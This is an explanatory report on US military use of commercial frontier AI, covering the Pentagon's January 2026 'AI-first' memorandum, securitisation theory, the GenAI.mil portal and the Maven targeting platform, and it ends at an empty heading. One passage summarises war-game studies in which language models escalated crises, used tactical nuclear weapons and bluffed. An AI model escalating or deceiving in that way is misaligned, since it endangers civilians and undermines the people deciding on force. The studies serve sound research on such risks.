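# Military deployment of frontier AI and the pressure to project power

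## How commercial AI models reach a military, and the reasons given for using them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Most are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise, write code and use software tools. A few companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and sell them mostly to civilians. Since 2024, and much faster since January 2026, the US Department of Defense has put these models on its classified networks and used them in planning strikes. (The administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.) Officials say national security justifies this. Critics say it makes it easier to use force abroad and takes money and talent from other work.

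AI companies have the chips and specialists that a military would need to train its own frontier model. They also recover their costs from civilian customers and replace their products quickly. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, measured the gap between model generations in weeks, according to América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto*. At that pace, a model that a defence programme took years to deliver would be obsolete on arrival. Legislators have also pushed for commercial AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) notes that both armed services committees wrote its integration into their versions of the 2026 defence bill. However, a company that sells a model to a military may have views about how the military uses it.

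### From public release to a soldier's screen

Anthropic released its model, Claude, to the public in 2023. Claude entered classified work through another company's contracts. In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that already sold software to the Pentagon, and with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In July 2025, the Pentagon contracted directly with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

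The computers that would later run Claude had received security approval even earlier. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, grades cloud services by "Impact Level". *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that Level 6 admits data up to "secret", one step below top secret. Palantir obtained that grade for its cloud in October 2022, when only Microsoft and AWS also held it, according to AIwire's *Palantir Announces Expansion of Federal Cloud Service with DOD IL6 Accreditation* (2022). Claude was added to that cloud two years later. The grade is evidence that the cloud protects secrets from theft and tampering, but not that a model running there gives correct answers.

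Installation means copying the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, onto machines inside a classified network. Such a network holds secret government material, is cut off from the public internet, and runs only approved software. Users reached Claude through Palantir's platform, which connected to the model through SageMaker, an Amazon service for running AI models, inside Palantir's approved environment (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Google instead won Level 6 approval for its own cloud, including an "air-gapped" appliance with no outside connection, as Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced in May 2025. Anthropic now also offers separate Claude Gov models for classified use, according to its product page, *Claude for government*.

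A model that only answers typed questions is of limited use to an intelligence analyst, so contractors connect it to the software that already holds the data. At the Pentagon, that is mainly the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts pulled satellite images and drone footage from Maven and fed them to language models, which helped identify targets and drafted summaries for senior officers. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, which relays the BBC's report, also cites Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University as saying that removing a model is slow and difficult once it is built into larger systems.

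Both the supplier's usage policy and its contract with the military can limit how a model is used. The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector* reported that Anthropic's usage policy in 2024 expressly allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis and advance warning of military activities. A contract may repeat the supplier's limits or override them. The Pentagon has pressed for an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use a model for anything the law allows. OpenAI says its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

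Companies also limit how their models can be used by training them to decline some requests. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The request could be innocent, since a chatbot that will not discuss explosives is useless to a bomb-disposal officer. But refusals are the only limit that takes effect at the moment of use, without anyone having to consult a contract.

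### Four kinds of use

Most of the people whom military AI reaches do office work, where an error usually wastes a few hours of someone's time. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile commentary from Savage Minds. The portal first offered Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

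Decision support is the sorting of information for people who must make decisions, including those who choose targets. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a Ukrainian deputy defence minister who said that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and helps to put targets on a map. Language models do not do all of this work, and armies used narrower image-recognition software for such tasks well before they had language models.

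In cyber operations, the models search software for flaws. Defenders do this to repair the flaws and attackers do it to break in, so it is hard to write a rule that limits this use by describing the task. In weapons control, software steers a weapon or chooses its target. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has pitted AI agents against experienced pilots in simulated air combat, but those agents were purpose-built programs, and a language model is poorly suited to flying a jet.

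The most important distinction in practice is between decision support and weapons control, but it is less clear than the labels suggest. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That commitment does not cover how long they look at the evidence first. An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds still makes the final decision but may contribute very little to it. People are also prone to automation bias, which means they accept a machine's output without the checking they would otherwise do.

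### Five reasons, and what each one assumes

Pentagon leaders describe AI adoption as a race. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in January 2026 that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries" in adopting AI. This assumes that a rival could overtake the United States and that the side that adopts AI sooner fights better. These claims need separate evidence, because an army can install a model early and gain little from it. Hegseth used America's lead as a reason to adopt AI faster, but being behind would have supported the same conclusion.

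Commanders say they use AI to make decisions faster. Cooper said AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. When Claude entered classified work, Palantir's technology chief promised "decision advantage" in a press release (TechPowerUp, 2024). This reasoning assumes that thinking time was holding operations back and that nothing useful happened in the time saved. That is clearly true in some cases, such as when an analyst spends a day finding the right image, but less clearly so when the hours went into getting a second opinion.

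Precision is the most humane of the five reasons. A system that compares more sources than any staff could read might mistake fewer civilian buildings for military ones. That requires the model to be more accurate than the people it assists, under wartime conditions and on data unlike its training material, and commanders must not use the added accuracy to strike more targets. Chatham House accepts that AI can give commanders a fuller picture, but points out that language models work by statistical prediction and will sometimes be wrong. Precision can at least be measured, and a military could publish error rates with and without the software.

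Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, describe pressure on US forces to adopt AI quickly so that their deterrent stays credible. Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes, and an opponent can see announcements, budgets and the results of operations, but not what runs on a classified network. Part of the deterrent value therefore comes from publicity. Annett and Giordano call AI leadership a form of "external signaling". This assumes that the signal will make the opponent hold back, but the opponent might arm faster instead.

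Independence from foreign suppliers is an argument for American AI only when the buyer is American. A Pentagon official praised GenAI.mil as resting on a "resilient American technology stack", while NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir, an American company, in 2025. The argument assumes that a foreign supplier might cut off or tamper with the product and a domestic one would not. Anthropic, a domestic supplier to the Pentagon, has complicated that assumption. In February 2026 it refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was still before the courts in October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

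Critics respond to these reasons with three concerns. The first is about power projection, a state's ability to send and sustain military force beyond its own territory, as in American air strikes on Iran. Critics worry that software that shortens planning also lowers the threshold for such strikes.

Kyle Stanford, an analyst at the market-data firm PitchBook, put US defence spending at $1 trillion and the part for AI and autonomous systems at $13.5 billion, a little over 1 per cent. The opportunity cost of that $13.5 billion is the value of its best alternative use, which might be repairing ships that now sit in dock. Computing power and skilled people also have opportunity costs, and these may well be larger than one would estimate from the money alone.

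A culture is militarised when military aims, language and loyalties become normal in formerly civilian institutions, or displace restraint in armed forces. For example, an engineer might join a company to build a writing assistant, and at first need a special reason to work on targeting. If she later needs a special reason to decline that work, the culture around her has changed, regardless of the company's published principles.

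### Securitisation

A national security narrative is a public account that presents a technology as decisive for a nation's safety, and therefore as a reason for speed, secrecy or exceptional treatment. The standard theory of how such accounts gain force comes from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998). They define securitisation as the process by which an issue is accepted as an existential threat, so that measures outside normal rules become permissible. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the old idea that security concerns survival, but held that issues become security issues through speech, in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Calling something a security matter is itself an act, like making a promise or a bet. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with naming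 a ship.

If a minister tells parliament that the nation will not survive if it falls behind in AI, that is a securitising move. The issue is securitised only if parliament agrees and, for example, lets the ministry buy software without competitive bids. Which audience has to agree depends on the case. *'Securitization' revisited*, by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, cites Paul Roe's example of Tony Blair, who failed to win over the British public on the 2003 invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament. The review also covers research on avian flu, in which Jeremy Youde warned that governments can devote so much to one threat that they leave themselves exposed to others.

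The main objection is that the theory treats real dangers as mere talk. Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, found the concept useful for studying how security policy gets made, but rejected the implication that it is unimportant whether states "really" face dangers. He argued that politicians do misperceive threats, but large numbers of them do not all imagine the same threat at once, and that some situations do call for urgent action. Scholars should therefore study threats both as perceptions and as facts.

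Defenders answer that the theory takes no position on whether a threat is real, rather than denying it, because evidence alone never explains why a community comes to fear one thing and not another. Rita Floyd, a political scientist at Birmingham, moved further towards Knudsen and developed a theory of when securitisation is morally justified, which she introduces in *Symposium introduction*. The defenders' answer is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't support the common inference from "officials use this threat to get what they want" to "the threat is empty". China's military AI programme can be entirely real, and a speech about it can still have had no effect on a given purchase, so the two questions need separate evidence.

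### Did the narrative shape the decision?

For the question of effect, Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, offers the best starting point. She counts a securitisation as complete when someone identifies a threat, the same actor (or a subordinate) then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by that threat. Nothing extraordinary has to happen, which suits the purchase of software, since most of that stays within ordinary law. But she lets the actor's own justification settle the matter, even if the actor is insincere and mainly wants status or funding. For her purpose, which is to respect what practitioners themselves regard as security, this is consistent. As a test of cause it is too lenient. An official can attach a threat to a purchase that was coming anyway, and Floyd herself criticises another scholar's definition for failing to exclude policies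 that "actors would have launched regardless". A stricter test keeps her attention to behaviour and asks:

1. Did the decision change when the narrative did?
2. Would a commercial or operational motive have produced the same decision anyway?
3. Do contracts, court records or budgets match the stated reason?

Timing can rule out some explanations for a military's decision to use a commercial model. Palantir won approval to host secret data some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a race in language models cannot explain that approval. Timing is much weaker evidence that an explanation is correct, because new models, new ministers and new slogans tend to appear at about the same time.

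Militaries and their suppliers also have other motives. An employer with 3 million people has reason to buy writing assistants whatever China does, and Hegseth himself promised a "more efficient and impactful" workforce in his message at the launch of GenAI.mil. Suppliers want revenue. Even if one of these motives would have been enough on its own, the narrative of a Chinese threat may also have influenced the decision, since a decision can have two sufficient causes. But the burden of proof then falls on whoever claims that the threat made the difference.

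Contracts and other records are the strongest evidence of why a military uses a commercial model, but they are also the most difficult to get. If officials cite a race, the contract should reflect it, in a deadline or in a capability that the rival has. A contract for summarising email fits the efficiency motive better. Much of this paperwork is secret. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), and where no document is public, outsiders cannot tell what the motive was.

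The questions should be asked about the terms of a decision as well as the decision itself. A military might have bought the same model for efficiency alone, but skipped months of testing because of the race narrative. Annett and Giordano warn that pressure to adopt quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation and debate.

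## The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the Pentagon to become "AI-first". His six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), turns the race narrative into orders with deadlines. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer writing for the programme managers who have to meet those deadlines, calls it "a complete shift from principles to timelines" in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Two companion memoranda of the same date reorganised the Pentagon's data platform and its innovation offices, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

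### Seven projects

Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, who reports progress to the deputy secretary every month and had six months to give a first demonstration.

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. They are to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.
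- Ender's Foundry produces combat simulations. The name seems to come from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy commands a real war that he believes is a simulation.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence, such as details of an enemy's radar, into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, which it would move from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
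- GenAI.mil is the portal to commercial models that the Pentagon had already opened.
- Enterprise Agents develops a playbook for using AI agents in office work.

Project Grant has the vaguest description and may matter most for the use of force abroad. A static posture is something like a fleet stationed near a rival's coast. "Dynamic pressure" suggests a series of moves against an opponent, with software to analyze the reaction to each one. If planning and measuring such moves took little effort, a government might make more of them. But the memorandum describes the project in only one sentence, and other initiatives are left to classified annexes, so the wording is weak evidence of what the project does.

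### How the orders speed things up

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads AI adoption across the Pentagon, to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release. He also made meeting that deadline "a primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that updates slowly can lose a contract to a faster one with a worse product.

The deadline conflicts with the Pentagon's security procedures. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network, and Courtney found that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to grant one. The Army has the added difficulty that approval for an office network does not cover the devices soldiers carry in the field.

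To close that gap, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory" requirements, meaning rules the Pentagon made for itself rather than rules Congress enacted. His list of possible "blockers" includes security approvals, contracting and hiring, but also testing and certification. Courtney thinks the board is too weak because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear and creates no standing way for one service to accept a model that another has approved. Someone worried about safety would say the board is too strong. It can waive a rule that delays a model by three months, and that rule may be a pointless form or the only serious test the model will get.

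Other orders make officials justify withholding data or leaving out AI. An office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must explain why to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. Commanders whose exercises do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a review of their funding. This gives them a reason to add AI whether or not it helps, and it puts at risk some exercises that the Pentagon needs. Units have to practise operating when an enemy jams their network, and the Pentagon needs some exercises without AI to tell how much difference it makes.

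The strategy's order on contracts caused the most trouble. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the acquisition office 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had sought this clause in negotiations, and the order made it a general requirement. Anthropic refused such terms, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

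There is a good argument for the clause. Limits on military use should be set by a government that voters can remove, not by a software company, and a commander should not discover mid-operation that a supplier has changed its terms. However, much American military restraint rests on policy rather than law. The clause removes the supplier's rules and the Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own, which leaves statutes and the law of war as the only firm limits.

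Hegseth also banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" and ordered benchmarks for "objectivity" within 90 days. The ban matters because a contract cannot override refusals trained into a model. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the new terms to conflict with common commercial safety guardrails and suggests that some suppliers may need a separate product line for the military.

### A race without a named rival

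The memorandum's argument depends on Hegseth's premise that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This is a securitising move, but he addressed it to his subordinates, who have to obey him. He did not have to persuade Congress, and the board cannot waive rules that Congress has written into law.

The memorandum names no rival state. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes it as partly a response to China's military buildup, which is plausible, and the classified annexes may well discuss China. But Hegseth wrote that the quickening pace of "commercial AI innovation" at American companies fuels the race. The 30-day period starts when a company releases a product and does not depend on China's progress.

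One reasonable defense of the 30-day rule is that the 30 days should run from public release because a rival may be able to get the same model through a front company from that day. This doesn't explain why the budget for an exercise without AI should have to be justified.

Timing also limits what the race argument can explain. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a month before Hegseth made it one of his seven projects, so his memorandum cannot have caused the launch. The memorandum did change the terms on which the Pentagon buys and deploys models, and the case that the race argument had an effect is strongest for those changes.

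### "The risks of imperfect alignment"

In his most disputed sentence, Hegseth asks the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model does what the people responsible for it intend. No supplier offers perfect alignment, so a military that waited for it would never use a language model. Few people would object to the sentence if that were all it meant.

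Another argument for speed is that older models are usually worse, and a slow approval process keeps their known faults in service after the supplier has fixed them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the related point that troops who rely on a single supplier fall behind if that supplier does (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). People also learn to use these tools mainly by using them, so a force that starts late has inexperienced users as well as old software. The Pentagon's chief AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

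Still, Hegseth compares two risks without estimating either, and he applies the same comparison to every use of AI. He is surely right about travel claims, where the worst outcome is an incorrect reimbursement, but an error in a target list can kill people who had nothing to do with the war.

The choice is usually between fielding a model after 30 days and fielding it after 90, with 60 more days of testing. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on how much a rival gains in two months and how many serious faults the tests would catch. Hegseth says the United States is ahead, and if he is right, a two-month delay should do it less harm.

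Speed and alignment do not always conflict. If an officer finds that a planning tool has invented a source, her staff will start checking everything by hand, and the unit may become slower than it was before it had the tool.

### What simulated crises can show

Some researchers have looked for military misalignment by having language models play war games. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight fictional countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from a menu of actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that opened with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, even from the calm opening, with jumps that were hard to predict, though nuclear attacks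 were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

Those models are now outdated, but newer ones have not removed the concern. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. No model chose to give way to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence. The models also bluffed and reasoned at length about what the other side believed.

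Games like these can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and that models differ under the same rules, but not how often the behaviour would occur in a real headquarters. The researchers choose which actions are available, and including nuclear options encourages the models to use them. The models face no consequences, may treat the game as fiction, and have no staff or superiors to argue with. No one is known to have proposed giving a language model command of a country. A planner would ask it for options and then choose, so the more relevant experiment would measure whether human officers pick more aggressive plans when a model drafts them.

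Even so, the Pentagon has little basis for dismissing simulations. Ender's Foundry exists to produce them, and Hegseth wants their results to feed quickly into operations. If a simulation is good enough for developing tactics, its results should also count when they reflect badly on the models.

### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 45, saying much of its work was redundant. The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

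Duplication is a problem in military testing, though Courtney's examples come from the separate services. Suppose the Air Force certifies an AI system that predicts failures in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would start over, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. Each service decides for itself which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample must be and which attacks a system must withstand. A common standard, which Courtney recommends, would save months without making the requirements less strict. But people would have to write and enforce it, and a central testing office with half its former staff has fewer people available for that work.

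Frequent updates also make testing harder. Test results apply to the model tested, and under the 30-day rule that model may be replaced before the testers finish. The Pentagon would need tests that it can repeat in days. This is feasible for some properties, such as whether a model leaks data under attack, but much less so for how officers behave after relying on a model for six months.

### What the 2024 rules had that these lack

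President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, of October 2024, also presented AI as a competition and told agencies to adopt it faster. It differed in its accompanying framework, which prohibited certain uses outright, including removing humans from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks in advance, test the system in realistic conditions, and train its operators to guard against automation bias. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements but had to give written reasons.

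Hegseth's memorandum contains no list of forbidden uses and no category of high-impact ones. The models it rules out are outdated, ideologically tuned or limited by a supplier's policy. His orders require officials to justify withholding data, whereas the 2024 framework required them to justify skipping a safeguard.

The Pentagon also had its own rules, including five ethical principles for AI adopted in 2020 and a 2022 strategy that called responsible AI a "force multiplier". Hegseth put "Responsible AI" in quotation marks, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He did not repeal the principles or the strategy by name, but he ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new memorandum.

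### The limits that Congress sets

The board cannot waive statutes such as the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act had become law three weeks earlier, on December 18, 2025. As Courtney summarises it, the act gives the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on the security of AI systems, covering threats such as tampering with a model or tricking it through hidden instructions. The Pentagon must also set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing models, with standards for performance, testing and ethical use. Other sections call for sandboxes, where staff can try out AI safely, and for cybersecurity training to cover AI.

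These duties are binding, but they mostly require the Pentagon to write rules and let it decide what the rules contain. The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons, that people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from a Pentagon directive, not a statute. On the plain wording of Hegseth's memorandum, the board could waive parts of the directive's review process.

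On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting a fiscal 2027 bill that would close that opening. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the human-judgment rule and the review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in and shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the bill does not include that ban. It would assign the job of checking that these systems work to the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

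This is a limited revolt. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats. The war in Iran has delayed the bill. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war. Staff began to reconcile the two texts in September, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no vote before December. On December 1 members were still trying to add limits on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Senate's AI rules were therefore still a proposal eleven months after Hegseth's memorandum took effect.

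### GenAI.mil in use

GenAI.mil is the project with the most public results. One month after its launch, officials counted over 800,000 users, according to GovCIO Media. It had more than a million after two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and the Pentagon reported 1.3 million after five. The total was almost 1.7 million in early July, according to Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. By late September, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week, about two-thirds of the 3 million people entitled to log on. A weekly count is more impressive than a running total, which includes people who tried the portal once and never came back.

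The portal gained new models more slowly than new users. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for the portal on February 9, and Vincent reported on August 31 that it had arrived, along with Grok. Adding a supplier takes more work than updating a model already in place, so this is not strictly a breach of the 30-day rule. But it took almost seven months, even though Hegseth had told the whole department that year to treat delay as a danger. Both products were cleared for sensitive unclassified data, whereas Hegseth had promised models "at all classification levels".

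In February, BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported early complaints about the portal's quality. Some users liked it for memos and slides, while others worried about invented facts and answers that drew on stored Google search results. One defence official called the portal "a collection of stovepiped commercial products", meaning tools that do not work with one another.

By September, an official who liked the technology was complaining that the GenAI.mil portal did not let other software call its models, did not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents. The official pays for Claude at home and, Vincent reports, uses it to finish in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with a claim by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that users had already made more than 100,000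 custom agents, which Edwards (2026) reported in July in *Cameron Stanley*. Perhaps the two mean different things by "agent". Some products use the word for a chatbot with saved instructions, which cannot carry out a job on its own.

Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to judge its AI projects by how much people use them and what they do for the mission, and to base future funding mainly on the results. The totals that officials have announced measure use. Another official told Vincent about an order that staff not bring work into the office until they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to make people learn, which is sensible, but everyone who complies adds to the user count whether or not their work improves.

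## The Maven targeting platform and what language models add to it

The language models on the Maven Smart System help people choose targets, unlike the office tools on GenAI.mil. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

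Special operators in Somalia, among the first users of the early software, found it useless and disconnected it. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software's detections were wrong more than half the time even after the operators gave it another chance. It had some successes. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's platform for targeting. Two years later, the corps used it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, sending as many as 267 in one day.

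### From sensor to strike

Maven puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. Analysts used to move between eight or nine separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources to its version by 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

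Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects, draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, showed an audience how a user turns an object on the screen into a "detection" with three clicks and sends it to the people who decide what to do about it.

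Once a truck is correctly labelled, soldiers still have to locate it precisely, establish that they may lawfully strike it, and decide whether it matters more than other targets. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer, studied how the 18th Airborne Corps did this. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the software sends the request to strike up the chain of command for approval.

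Maven also proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the truck. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, choose one, and order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, the user watches drone or satellite feeds to see what the strike hit.

Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That matches the process Stanley demonstrated. But the software strongly influences what those people consider. If the vision model misses a second launcher, no yellow box appears, and an analyst who has learned to look for boxes may never examine that part of the picture.

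### What language models add

Vision models do the labelling. The language models run through a separate Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Claude has been the model it uses, though the Pentagon has ordered Claude's replacement.

At its simplest, a language model lets an analyst ask questions in plain language. She might ask which launchers have moved since yesterday instead of filtering the map by hand, as she once would have. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. For example, a model might find that trucks of one type return to the same warehouse every third night.

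Batir said the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop alternative plans for a commander to choose from. Palantir showed something similar in a 2023 demonstration, in which an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several plans and forwarded parts of one. CSIS notes that the demonstration depicted planned features, so it is better evidence of what Palantir wanted to build than of what officers now use.

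Maven also uses language models to handle documents. One tool analyses files that users upload, and another searches the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with which ally. Decisions about sharing are slow, so searching the rules this way could save a lot of time at little risk.

A language model's mistakes are harder to catch than a vision model's. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture. To check a pattern that a language model reports in 3,000 detections, she would have to go through the detections herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save her. A draft plan is even harder to check, because the screen doesn't show the options the model left out.

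### How much faster is it?

The best-known productivity figure comes from Probasco. In an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and a targeting cell of about 20 people to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell was widely considered the most efficient in US history.

Probasco's team attended one exercise and interviewed people who had built or used the system. The interviewees know it best, but they also have reasons to think well of it. Probasco left out operational details because the military was still using Maven, so the comparison doesn't include an accuracy figure. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon also fire at practice targets that aren't placed among civilians. The two cells worked 20 years apart, so better networks and ordinary software probably account for some of the gain.

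*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. Probasco's figure is a hundredfold cut in staff, which does not imply the same cut in time.

The only public estimate that separates the effect of computer vision from that of language models comes from an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. As CSIS reports it, computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and language models add a further fivefold gain. The NGA produced Maven's vision models, so the official was partly judging the agency's own work. It is also unclear which task the official had in mind, or whether errors rose.

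Even if both numbers are right, they give a misleading idea of what language models contribute. If a task took 100 minutes, a tenfold gain from vision models would cut it to 10, saving 90 minutes. A further fivefold gain from language models would cut it to 2, saving another 8.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The statement also says that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims can be true if one concerns a single target and the other the coordination of a whole command's strikes, but Stanley did not explain the difference.

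### Minutes per target

A faster targeting process can leave people less time to judge each target. CSIS writes that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Suppose a cell the size of the one in the exercises, with 20 people on duty around the clock, had handled 1,000 targets that day. It would have had 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes, or about 29 per target. If two people had to examine every target, each person would have had about 14 minutes per target.

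This is an illustration, since the Pentagon has not published its actual staffing in 2026, which was probably much larger. Planners had probably also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. On the other hand, a real cell spends time on candidates it rejects, on meals and on briefing the next shift.

Twenty-nine minutes may be plenty for a tank in open desert but far too little for an office building that could contain a clinic. It is also an average, and the pace varies. Stanley put the whole campaign at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At about 342 targets a day, the same 20 people would have a combined 84 minutes for each. Army leaders want to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, the cell would have a combined 72 seconds per decision.

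### Do people still check?

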